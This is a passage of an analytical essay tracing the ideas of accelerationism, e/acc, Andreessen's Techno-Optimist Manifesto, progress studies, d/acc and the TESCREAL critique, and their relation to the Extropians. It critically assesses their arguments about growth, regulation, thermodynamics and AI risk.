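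Thiel's main contribution was the argument, set out in "The End of the Future" (*National Review*, 2011), that progress had slowed since about 1970 almost everywhere outside computing. Airliners flew no faster, energy was no cheaper and cancer still killed people. He blamed much of the slowdown on regulation, often contrasting bits with atoms. A programmer could release software without asking anyone, while someone with a new drug or reactor needed years of approvals. He therefore found it unsurprising that talent and money had gone into software.

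Regulation may explain part of this contrast, but it can't explain all of it. Productivity growth slowed after 1973 in nearly every rich country, although their rules differed a great deal. Ideas also get harder to find in fields where regulators hardly interfere. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that America had used up its easy gains, such as free land and the first effects of mass education. If Cowen is right, there is less reason to expect that repealing rules would bring back the growth of the 1950s.

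Thiel also blamed the technology industry. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history of the new optimism, cites his complaint in *Zero to One* (2014) about "indefinite optimism". An indefinite optimist expects the future to be better but has no idea how, and so "sees no reason to design it concretely". Thiel wanted founders to decide what the future should contain and then build it. This is in tension with Hayek's trust in an order that nobody had designed, although a firm can follow its own plan in a market full of rival plans.

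In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer, an analyst at George Mason's Mercatus Center, turned the objection to prior approval into a policy. People would be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and anyone who wanted to stop them would have to show that serious harm would follow. Thierer argued that society could deal with most problems after they appeared, through lawsuits, insurance, public criticism and existing law. His model was the Clinton administration's decision in the 1990s to let private companies lead on the Internet, and he wanted to treat driverless cars and commercial drones the same way. He drew heavily on Virginia Postrel's defence of trial and error and wrote in the formal language of regulatory filings.

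Thierer did accept precaution for harms that are probable, immediate and irreversible or catastrophic. That makes his rule more practical than a blanket objection to regulation, but officials still have to decide which new technologies pose such harms before anyone has much experience of them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what it will do, but hard to control once its effects are clear, because by then companies and customers depend on it. Thierer's rule avoids banning harmless technologies but means acting late on harmful ones, which is usually a good trade-off for something like a website.

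In 2019 Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, called in *The Atlantic* for a "new science of progress". They wanted scholars to study why living standards had risen so much over two centuries and how to make them rise faster. *The New Atlantis* describes the movement that followed, usually called progress studies, and the related "abundance" movement, whose members try to remove obstacles to housing, clean energy, public works and science.

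Progress studies differs from the older arguments because it treats the effect of a rule as an empirical question. A researcher might conclude that an environmental review delays solar farms for no benefit, but that a vaccine trial is worth the time it takes. Members of the movement can therefore oppose many specific restrictions without believing that restriction itself is wrong. Many also want governments to spend more on research, as the L5 Society had wanted them to spend more on space.

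### Nick Land

A very different defence of unrestrained technology had grown up in England. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land was the main figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick University, a group that mixed French philosophy with cyberpunk fiction, dance music, amphetamines and the occult. According to *Accelerationism, AI and Dark MAGA* (Evans, 2025), the unit had no large grant or official status and existed mainly as a piece of paper on a door.

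Land argued that capitalism and computing form a self-reinforcing process that people cannot control and that uses them for its own growth. The label "accelerationism" came later, from a critic. Evans quotes Land as having "no interest in human liberation" and wanting to liberate the means of production instead. Land wrote in his essay "Meltdown" that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", but he did not offer this as a warning.

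Evans calls accelerationism a "nihilist version" of Extropianism. Both were enthusiastic about markets and machines, and Land's attitude resembles Hans Moravec's indifference to people whom robots would leave behind. But a person who wants to live for centuries values technology as a means, and would reject a machine that made the economy grow faster and then killed everyone. Land gives no reason to reject such a machine, so his argument can't support anyone who wants faster technology for the sake of patients, workers or their own lifespan, even if they share his view of regulation.

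Land's group also used the word "hyperstition" for fictions that help to bring about what they describe. If enough investors believe that an unstoppable technological future is coming, they will fund it, and its arrival will seem to have been inevitable.

Accelerationists later split. Some, including the critic Mark Fisher, wanted the left to use new technology to outdo capitalism. Land moved to Shanghai and took up the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, an American blogger who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. In his essay "The Dark Enlightenment", Land praised the idea of a state run like a company, with a chief executive in charge and residents who could leave but not vote. Evans reports that Land also adopted far-right claims about race and intelligence.

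### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing and AI at Google, introduced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, on Twitter under the name Beff Jezos. The New Atlantis reports that he called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and later admitted that the announcement had been partly a joke. The name mocked effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time and has funded much of the research on AI risk. Verdon also disagreed with its members about charity. Mother Jones quotes him as writing that donating money "is a waste", because a charity, unlike a company, does not sustain itself and grow.

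His serious case is in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the second also a pseudonym, published on 10 July. They called the text a quickly assembled set of points. The main line of argument runs as follows:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work, and turns it into entropy. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which this has happened.
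2. Living things copy themselves because more copies capture more free energy. Evolution is a special case of the first step.
3. Intelligence does the same job faster, by spotting patterns that lead to resources.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people. A market moves resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
5. People should help this process along and follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and cleverer civilisations.

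A footnote credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Verdon and bayeslord also wrote that, unlike transhumanism, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They expected machines to carry intelligence to the stars, and compared attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe.

Many transhumanists hope to move into a computer themselves, but they want particular people to survive the move. Verdon and bayeslord wanted intelligence to continue, and did not say who would be left. They told readers not to worry about powerful machines that are not conscious, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They gave no evidence for this, and nobody knows whether consciousness helps a machine to compete.

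### What the physics supports

The first step relies on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, and the physics itself is sound. England started from a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. For a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

Here P(forward) is the probability that the system follows a particular path, P(reverse) is the probability that it follows the same path backwards, and Q is the heat it gives off along the forward path. k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature, T, into energy. A change that gives off heat equal to ten times kT is about 22,000 times as likely to happen as to reverse.

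Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, explains how England used this. When light or vibration feeds energy into a collection of particles, some arrangements absorb more of it than others. The absorbed energy can push the particles over a barrier into a new arrangement, and once they have lost that energy as heat, they are unlikely to return to the old one. Over time, they may settle into arrangements that look well suited to that energy source. England called this dissipative adaptation. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), he and his colleagues stressed that they had not referred to self-replication, so the mechanism could work in matter that never copies itself.

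Verdon and bayeslord went well beyond this. Crooks's relation compares a path with its own reverse, whereas they needed to compare it with every other path the system might take. A boulder that has fallen off a cliff will not jump back up, but that doesn't mean it was likely to fall. Marsh makes a similar point and calls the link between England's formula and real physical systems "still somewhat controversial". In one simulation by England and two colleagues, the particles absorbed a lot of energy and changed irreversibly into forms that absorbed less. England warned, in a passage quoted in a comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". More generally, according to a review in *Inference*, no known principle identifies what systems far from equilibrium will maximise.

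Applying the theory to the universe as a whole raises further problems. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, checks England's derivation, finds it essentially correct, and lists the conditions it needs, including an outside source of useful energy. The Earth has the Sun, but as far as anyone knows the universe has nothing outside it, so the theory does not apply to it.

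Life is not especially good at producing entropy either. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a forest or on bare soil. Mercury, which has no life, receives about as much sunlight in total as the Earth. By the essay's calculation, you would make the most entropy from a given amount of food by throwing it into a black hole, not by feeding it to bacteria. The universe's largest black holes already have more than a trillion trillion times the entropy of all its stars.

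If Verdon and bayeslord cared about civilisation rather than waste heat, as a defender could answer, then their argument changes subject halfway through. They start by claiming that the universe favours whatever turns free energy into entropy, but end by claiming that people should turn it into "utility", a word they never define. Nobody thinks a fire is forty times as valuable as a person, though one that burns a kilogram of wood an hour turns free energy into heat about forty times as fast.

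England had seen people draw large conclusions from his work before. The novelist Dan Brown made him a character in *Origin* (2017), a thriller in which physics seems to do away with God. England is an ordained rabbi, and Jewish Review of Books' *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life* mentions that he objected in the *Wall Street Journal*. In a 2020 podcast, Carroll's *Jeremy England on Biology, Thermodynamics, and the Bible*, he said that there is no sharp distinction in physics between a frog and a table, since both are collections of particles. The ideas that one of them is alive and that one matters more have to be added to the physics.

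### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the physics did show that the universe favours growing, energy-intensive civilisations, the last step of the argument would still need the premise that people ought to promote whatever nature favours. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers often move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step.

The missing premise, that people should further natural tendencies, is also false, or at least nobody lives by it. For most of history, a large share of children died of natural causes before they grew up, but parents did not conclude that they should hasten those deaths. Ageing is as regular a tendency as any in biology, and More spent his career arguing that people should defeat it.

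Appeals to the "will of the universe" also face a dilemma. If the growth of intelligence is inevitable, it doesn't need a movement to support it, and regulators can't harm it. If people can stop it, the choice is theirs, and they need some other reason to choose growth. Verdon and bayeslord attacked opponents who might slow progress down, so they evidently thought people could.

Some of their points suggest a better argument. Groups that gather more resources tend to displace groups that gather fewer, so people who care about anything should make sure their side keeps growing. This assumes only that people want their values to survive, and it is a serious reason for a country not to fall far behind its rivals. But it justifies only enough growth to stay safe, which may be much less than the maximum, and it counts against e/acc if the winners are machines that don't share anyone's values.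 People can also limit a contest that harms all the contestants, as athletes do when they agree to drug tests.

### Variance and regulation

The *Notes* also contain an argument about regulation that doesn't depend on the will of the universe. Verdon and bayeslord objected that officials use crude models of a chaotic system, that information decays as it moves up a hierarchy, and that the corruption of a few people at the top can spoil everything beneath them. This restates Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge in engineering terms. Their new claim was that even a state that could watch everything would fail, because no model simple enough for people to understand could capture an economy.

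If such a system is unpredictable, however, nobody can know that speeding it up will end well. Verdon and bayeslord accurately described their confidence as "faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

They also cited the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate set by the heritable variation in fitness. Something similar can happen among companies. If half of a group of equally large companies grow by 2 per cent a year and the other half by 6 per cent, the average growth rate rises by about 0.04 percentage points in the first year, because the faster half becomes a larger share of the group. If the rates are 0 and 8 per cent, which have the same average, the rise is about four times as large. Regulators who force every company to behave alike remove this variation and stop the improvement.

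This is the best idea in the *Notes*, and a good reason to be wary of rules that prescribe a single way of doing things. But selection favours companies that grow faster, whether because customers like what they make or because they dump their waste in a river. Fisher's result also concerns populations in which the failures disappear and the others carry on. If one failed experiment could kill everyone, more variety means more chances of that happening.

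The two founders took milder positions than their theory implied. According to The New Atlantis, both repeatedly said that they supported research on making AI serve human welfare, which bayeslord called "reliability engineering", while wanting "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". In an informal poll, e/acc's followers divided about evenly between left and right, but they shared an enemy in the "decel", short for decelerationist. By September 2023 there were so many such labels that a Twitter user quoted by Studio Dirt called them "pronouns for tech people".

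### The pause letter

For most of its first year, e/acc was a small online subculture. Then, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not pause quickly. It also called for auditing, certification and new regulators.

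More than a thousand people signed the letter at first, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Elon Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company that month. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a shorter statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, but no laboratory paused as the letter had asked.

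These events gave e/acc a well-known opponent. The New Atlantis notes that it was unusual for the builders of a technology to ask for limits on it before it had done much visible harm, whereas earlier programmers had fought export controls on encryption and liability for free software. Some of the companies may have hoped for rules that would keep out smaller competitors, but that hardly explains Bengio, a university professor, and the fear was much older than the companies. By then musicians as well as engineers had noticed the new movement, and Grimes warned its founders in an online discussion that they were "freaking people out" and that the panic would lead to the regulation they opposed.

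### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The movement's most powerful admirer was Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape in the 1990s and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which has invested in dozens of AI companies. On 16 October 2023 he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen 2023), a long series of short declarations, most of them beginning "We believe". The manifesto did not mention the pause letter, but it clearly opposed the pause that the letter's signatories demanded.

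Andreessen began by arguing that societies, "like sharks, grow or die", and that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations are shrinking and resources have "sharp limits", he said, only technology can keep growth going forever. The claim about population was wrong for the world as a whole, which was still adding about 70 million people a year. The claim about resources contradicts Julian Simon, whom Andreessen named as an inspiration and who had denied that resources are finite in any economic sense. Andreessen had better support for crediting technology with most of the rise in living standards since the eighteenth century. He cited electric light, vaccines and the end of famine in much of Asia.

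Andreessen defended markets with Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge, then cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else, mostly through lower prices. He concluded that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". Nordhaus's estimate is an average over half a century of American business, and it is good evidence against the view that inventors simply get rich at others' expense. It can't show that a particular invention does more good than harm, because it leaves out damage that prices don't reflect, such as the lead that petrol once put in children's blood.

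Andreessen also denied that technology could cause mass unemployment. He argued that comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Ricardo's principle means that people will always have something to sell, but it doesn't set the price. If a machine that costs a dollar an hour writes ten reports in that time, nobody will pay more than ten cents an hour to a person who writes one. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling carts, but the number of horses and mules in America still fell from about 26 million around 1915 to 3 million by 1960, because their work was no longer worth their feed. Three centuries of rising wages are evidence for Andreessen's view, but throughout that time machines left important work that only people could do.

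Andreessen wanted everyone in the world to use as much energy as Americans do, and then a thousand times more, supplied cleanly by nuclear fission and fusion. Eight billion people using energy at the American rate would need about 75 trillion watts, roughly four times what the world uses now, which is ambitious but imaginable. A thousand times that is about three-fifths of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, however clean its source, and this much would warm the planet's surface by more than 30 degrees Celsius. Andreessen described technology as having "no upper bound", but waste heat is a limit of the kind that *The Limits to Growth* was about. He may have meant the figure as a flourish, or expected people to use the energy in space.

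Andreessen then listed his enemies, which he said were bad ideas, not bad people. He described a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "the limits of growth", and claimed that many of the ideas behind it came from Communism. But the concept of existential risk came from Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist from the Extropians' email list. Andreessen also wrote that people invented the precautionary principle to stop nuclear power, although it probably began in German environmental law. Risk management, another term on his list, is routine work for the engineers who would run the nuclear reactors he wanted.

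His most serious charge was that slowing AI "will cost lives", and that deaths a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". His examples were car crashes, pandemics and soldiers killed by their own side. He was right that delay can kill and that critics often leave out such deaths. But the pause proposed in the open letter would have lasted six months and applied only to training the most powerful general models. Work on driving software and most medical AI could have continued. The charge is stronger against a long halt, because general models may speed up research of every kind.

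Calling it murder also assumes that building AI carries no comparable risk. Andreessen had defended that assumption in June 2023 in "Why AI Will Save the World", arguing that AI is mathematics and code without desires, and that expecting it to decide to kill people is a "profound category error". But a chess program can beat people without wanting to win, and a machine that skilfully pursued a harmful goal would be dangerous whether or not it felt anything. If people who delay a useful AI are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, then people who release a harmful one must be responsible for the deaths it causes, a responsibility Andreessen never mentioned.

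Andreessen denied that he was writing politics or predicting utopia. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected both claims the next day. The first denial is hard to take seriously because Andreessen lists socialism, "statism" and central planning among his enemies. The second is more defensible. He adopted the economist Thomas Sowell's "constrained vision", which takes people as they are and expects improvement at the margin. But he also wanted 50 billion people, prices near zero, and energy and intelligence driven "to infinity".

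Andreessen listed 56 "patron saints" in place of references. They include Hayek, Simon, Postrel, Ray Kurzweil, George Gilder and Louis Rossetto, the *Wired* editor who had answered Barbrook and Cameron. Max More is not on the list. It does include John Galt, the fictional hero of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, and Filippo Marinetti, the Italian poet who wrote the *Futurist Manifesto* in 1909 and helped to write a founding programme of Italian fascism ten years later. Andreessen reworked a passage from the 1909 text, replacing poetry with technology as the "violent assault on the forces of the unknown", and identified it only as coming from "a manifesto of a different time and place".

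Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, another of the saints, but reversed its meaning. Andreessen's machine "works for us" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is", while Land expected it to dispose of us. People who had followed the older accelerationism were unimpressed. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismissed e/acc as a new name for free-market optimism. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* described Andreessen as worshipping the machine. Both criticisms fit the manifesto better than the *Notes*, which at least considered a future without human beings.

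Beff Jezos and bayeslord head the list of saints. Six weeks later *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Verdon, who by then had founded Extropic, which designs computer chips that use random heat fluctuations to run AI programs. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, he told Lonsdale that he had started e/acc as a cultural counterforce to people who spread distrust of technology. Extropic showed its first prototype hardware in October 2025, so Verdon, like Andreessen, now stands to profit if AI develops quickly. On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast in which the two business partners defend the manifesto.

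## What the new optimists share with the Extropians, and what they do not

Guillaume Verdon named his company Extropic, a word that readers of Max More would have recognised, and several of the new optimists' arguments resemble the Extropians'. But similar arguments can arise independently, so showing that an idea passed from the Extropians to e/acc or to Marc Andreessen requires a citation, an acknowledgement or somebody who belonged to both groups. Where both sides cite the same older author, usually Friedrich Hayek or Julian Simon, that shared source is enough to explain the similarity. It is safest to treat the other similarities as independent until better evidence turns up. Andreessen listed names instead of giving references, and the founders of e/acc put their *Notes* together quickly, so their failure to mention the Extropians is only weak evidence that the Extropians didn't influence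 them.

### The arguments side by side

| Idea | Extropians | New optimists | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Lies with those who want restrictions | Andreessen lists the precautionary principle as an enemy | Independent resemblance |
| Cost of delay | Ageing and disease kill people who wait | Blocking life-saving AI is "a form of murder" | Independent resemblance |
| Disarming alone | Malicious groups will carry on | China, or one company, will control AI | Independent resemblance |
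| Markets | Prices use knowledge that no planner has | The same, and capitalism is a form of intelligence | Hayek; for the addition, Nick Land |
| Growth | Has no fixed limit | Has no fixed limit | Simon, in Andreessen's case |
| Entropy | Disorder, the opposite of extropy | What the universe favours | A real difference |
| Whose survival | Particular people, in whatever body | Intelligence (e/acc), people (Andreessen) | A real difference from e/acc |
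| Caution | Developers should take care | The market will make AI reliable | Independent resemblance |

The closest match between the two groups is an argument that comes from Hayek. In the 2003 version of his principles, More denied that experts could "understand and control the endless complexity" of an economy, and Verdon and his e/acc co-founder bayeslord argued the same in 2022. They didn't need More to learn this, because Hayek had won a Nobel prize in 1974 and libertarians everywhere read him. People in the technology industry could also have picked it up from the Extropians. The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* reprints a passage in which *Wired* described the group's hopes for "spontaneous order". The clearest debt to an earlier futurist in Verdon and bayeslord's text is to Land, whom they credited with the idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.

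Simon is on More's reading list and among Andreessen's patron saints, but his influence is harder to see in e/acc. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. He defines the first level as the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, nearly 9,000 times what people use now. Simon cared about what people got out of resources. If everyone bought appliances that did the same work with half the electricity, they would be better off by his standard but lower on Kardashev's scale. More agrees with Simon in "Peak Stuff", a September 2024 essay that questions the common belief that a growing economy uses more and more resources.

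The arguments about delay and disarmament probably have no single source. Economists were already measuring the harm from slow drug approvals in the 1970s, and generals have long warned against disarming alone. The Extropians and the new optimists also feared different rivals. In 2000 More worried about hidden groups with nanotechnology, while Andreessen warned in 2023 that China might win the race in AI. Verdon worries about a single company or government controlling AI. These fears lead to different policies. Someone who mainly fears China may want export controls on chips and may not mind if one American company gets far ahead, which Verdon would consider a disaster.

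Neither the *Notes* nor the manifesto contains a rule assigning the burden of proof. The closest modern counterpart to More's proactionary principle is Adam Thierer's permissionless innovation, which draws on Virginia Postrel. More, Thierer and Postrel were all libertarians arguing with regulators, which is enough to explain why they assign the burden of proof the same way.

More did write that careful development of powerful technologies "makes sense", which would look odd in the manifesto. Alexander Thomas, a critic at the University of East London, doubts that such statements mean much. In his book *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, he notes that More defines transhumanism partly as the study of technology's dangers, but that anyone who found the dangers greater than the benefits would seem to be contradicting transhumanism. This is a fair point about technology as a whole, but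 a transhumanist can still oppose a single technology, as Eliezer Yudkowsky does in wanting AI stopped.

Verdon told Fridman that he wanted the free market to produce reliable AI, and that he would support work on AI safety if nobody else were doing it. He also argued that safety has no natural stopping point, because even when a system is 99.9999 per cent safe, somebody can ask for another nine and demand more surveillance to get it. Air travel suggests that people can agree to stop, since regulators could always make flying a little safer by grounding more planes, but at some point they decide that the gain doesn't justify grounding more.

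Verdon doubts that a machine of human-level intelligence would quickly learn to build tiny robots and remake the world. He had spent nearly a decade using AI to engineer matter, and found that it takes a great many experiments or very costly simulations. More made much the same objection to a sudden Singularity in 1998. Verdon seems to have reached it through his own work, which makes it more convincing than if he had simply repeated More.

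### Extropians who welcomed e/acc

Giulio Prisco, an Italian futurist and former executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, is the clearest personal link between the Extropians and the new optimists. He discovered the Extropians in the 1990s and has called himself one ever since. He endorsed e/acc in December 2023, in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023). He wrote that e/acc gave him "similar vibes" and was about everything the Extropians' list used to discuss, from biotechnology to space. Prisco (2024), in *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, called it "a version of extropianism adapted to this decade". He also repeated an argument More had used against Bill Joy, saying that attempts to stop AI would leave it to China and terrorist groups.

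Prisco's endorsement shows that an old Extropian recognised himself in e/acc, but not that its founders had learned anything from people like him. He saw the same spirit in the Italian futurists and in the Russian cosmists, who hoped more than a century ago to settle space and raise the dead.

Prisco's one reservation was that e/acc needed "a human face". He reasoned that people are part of the universe, so their will is part of its will, and it can't be completely indifferent to them. That doesn't follow, since people are also part of the solar system, which is indifferent to them. Prisco thinks that nobody will control superintelligent machines in the long run and that "if anything, they will control us". He hopes that these "mind children" will take us with them to the stars. Both the phrase and the attitude recall Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*. Max More, by contrast, had wanted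 people to merge with computers to stay in control of them.

More assessed e/acc in an essay of 29 October 2024. In a summary reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Should You Take Experimental Life Extension Drugs?*, he wrote that e/acc had "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and in several writers on the Singularity. He criticised the instruction to follow the will of the universe, but concluded that e/acc was "more right than wrong". More is not a neutral judge of his own influence, and unacknowledged influence is hard to prove. He also proposed a variant, long/acc, for people who want faster progress mainly so that they can live longer. He may since have become less hopeful about the timing. Prisco, in *A conversation with Max More*, reports that More doubts that today's kinds of AI will solve ageing in the near future.

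Verdon probably borrowed the name of his company, Extropic, from the Extropians, but this is unconfirmed, and it would not show that he had borrowed their arguments. In 2003 More defined "extropic" as describing whatever embodies or furthers extropy, and the word is rare enough that Verdon probably knew where it came from. He told Fridman that the company grew out of frustration with quantum computers, whose engineers constantly have to remove random noise. Extropic's chips use such noise instead, but this doesn't explain the name. Anyone looking for an opposite to "entropic" could have come up with it independently, as a *Star Trek* novelist had done with "extropy" before More.

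### Entropy, the universe and the individual

More's extropy was the opposite of entropy, while Verdon told Fridman that e/acc was "pushing for entropy, novelty, disruption". The two ideas are physically compatible. A refrigerator keeps order inside by giving off heat, which creates more disorder outside. In Prisco's illustration, a bedroom left alone gets messy slowly, so the universe speeds this up by adding a teenager, a highly ordered thing that produces disorder faster than an empty room could. More and Verdon disagree about which part of this process matters, the living thing or the disorder it produces.

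Verdon also uses "entropy" in two senses. He means heat when he says that people produce more entropy than rocks do, but he means variety in opinions, companies and cultures when he says that society needs more of it. Variety is reasonable to want, but the physics of heat gives no reason to want it, since a country with one official newspaper can burn as much coal as a country with a hundred newspapers. Verdon also told Fridman that systems work best on the boundary between order and chaos, which would be odd advice if the goal were as much entropy as possible.

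In the 2003 principles, More described human beings as a transitional stage in evolution and called for "sustaining and quickening this evolutionary process", language a reader could easily mistake for e/acc. But he insisted that extropy was only a metaphor for whatever helps people flourish. By that definition, an AI that made people's lives worse would not be extropic however fast it grew, so an Extropian would have a reason to stop it.

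Verdon's theory contains no such test. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he promised on his Beff Jezos account to build "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". He told Fridman that the talk of gods was partly playful, and the Extropians were playful too, with their handshake and slogans. But Verdon's case for following the universe depends on the thermodynamics, while More could have made his argument without the word "extropy".

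The founders of e/acc wrote that, unlike transhumanists, they had no particular allegiance to biology. More says his essay points out errors in how they contrasted themselves with transhumanism, and this claim looks like one of them, since people who hope to move into computers want to keep the person, not the body. If a machine could run either a copy of your mind for a thousand years or a much cleverer mind that had never been human, most Extropians would have chosen the copy, though Moravec might have chosen the cleverer mind. The *Notes* give no reason to prefer the copy.

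Andreessen, who calls the techno-capital machine "pro-human", is closer to More here than to the founders of e/acc. Verdon has since softened his position. A later list of e/acc's goals, which Fridman read to him, includes greater human flourishing through a growing population.

### Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023. He agreed that technology had done people enormous good and that delay often does harm, but he thought its direction mattered as well as its speed. He called his alternative d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He proposed speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people, rather than those that make it easier to attack them. His examples included vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and encryption.

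Cleaning indoor air is one example of this kind of defence. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. If filters and ventilation prevent more than two thirds of those infections, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average and the outbreak dies out. This works no matter who started the outbreak or why, so nobody has to inspect laboratories or read other people's email. It therefore avoids much of the surveillance that Ray Kurzweil reluctantly accepted in 2000.

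Much of this resembles More's answer to Joy. More and Buterin both reject giving up whole fields, want better defences, distrust concentrated power and hope that people will merge with their machines. But More wanted open societies to develop the dangerous technologies faster and work on defences as they went, while Buterin wants the defences to come first. Buterin's approach is Nick Bostrom's differential technological development, and he told effective altruists that d/acc was a rebranding of it. This is one of the few well-documented links from the Extropians to the new optimists, and it runs through Bostrom, who was one of the most cautious members of the Extropians' list.

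Buterin made an exception for AI, which he thought could become a new kind of mind that people might not survive. In January 2025 he suggested legal liability as a first step. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a permission for them every week. A year later More argued that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI, so he would probably oppose such controls. Buterin's d/acc is closer to what More thought in 2000 than e/acc is, but it is closer still to what Bostrom wrote in 2002. Verdon told Fridman that d/acc was an attempt to find a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety.

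Defence and decentralisation can conflict. Spreading a technology widely is fairly safe when defenders have the advantage, and it keeps any one government from dominating. But when attackers have the advantage, it lets many more people do terrible damage, as Joy feared. An interviewer for Reason magazine asked Verdon about a "Second Amendment for AI", modelled on the American right to bear arms. That model works only if a well-armed public can stop one armed person. Such a public might stop a burglar, but it would do little against someone with an engineered virus.

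### The TESCREAL thesis

Some critics think that all these groups, and their opponents, descend from the same ideology. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. It stands for seven movements:

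- **Transhumanism** and **Extropianism**.
- **Singularitarianism**, the belief that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form a hope that intelligence will spread through the universe.
- **Rationalism**, here the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly.
- **Effective altruism**.
- **Longtermism**, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

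E/acc has no letter in the acronym TESCREAL, but Torres places it very close to effective altruism, which does. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet across. The two are about an inch apart on it, and both are three feet from AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased software and the exploitation of workers.

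In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres traced the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual task, to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argued that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

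Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's evidence, which came from the writings of leading figures, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres describe two waves of eugenics. Francis Galton started the first after Darwin, and its followers tried to control who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within a single generation. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share this ancestry, overlapping members, an expectation of utopia or apocalypse, and a preoccupation with IQ. Their list of rich supporters includes Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Andreessen and Buterin.

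The movements grouped under the acronym TESCREAL do share people and money, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom fit most of its letters. The evidence that these movements descend from eugenics is weaker. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. But the Extropians took their politics from Hayek and their optimism about resources from Simon. Their use of Huxley's word doesn't show that they inherited his ideas, and the name of Verdon's company, Extropic, doesn't show what he learned from More.

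Gebru and Torres have better support for their claim about attitudes. In 1996 Bostrom told the Extropians' mailing list that he thought black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023. Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska openly tried to rehabilitate eugenics. More's opposition to coercion rules out the forced sterilisations of first-wave eugenics, but it doesn't stop anyone from ranking people by intelligence. Quotations from prominent people can't show how widespread such views are. That would take a survey comparing people who build AI with others of similar age and training. To blame these views for harmful products, you would also need to show that companies with no interest in AGI make less harmful ones.

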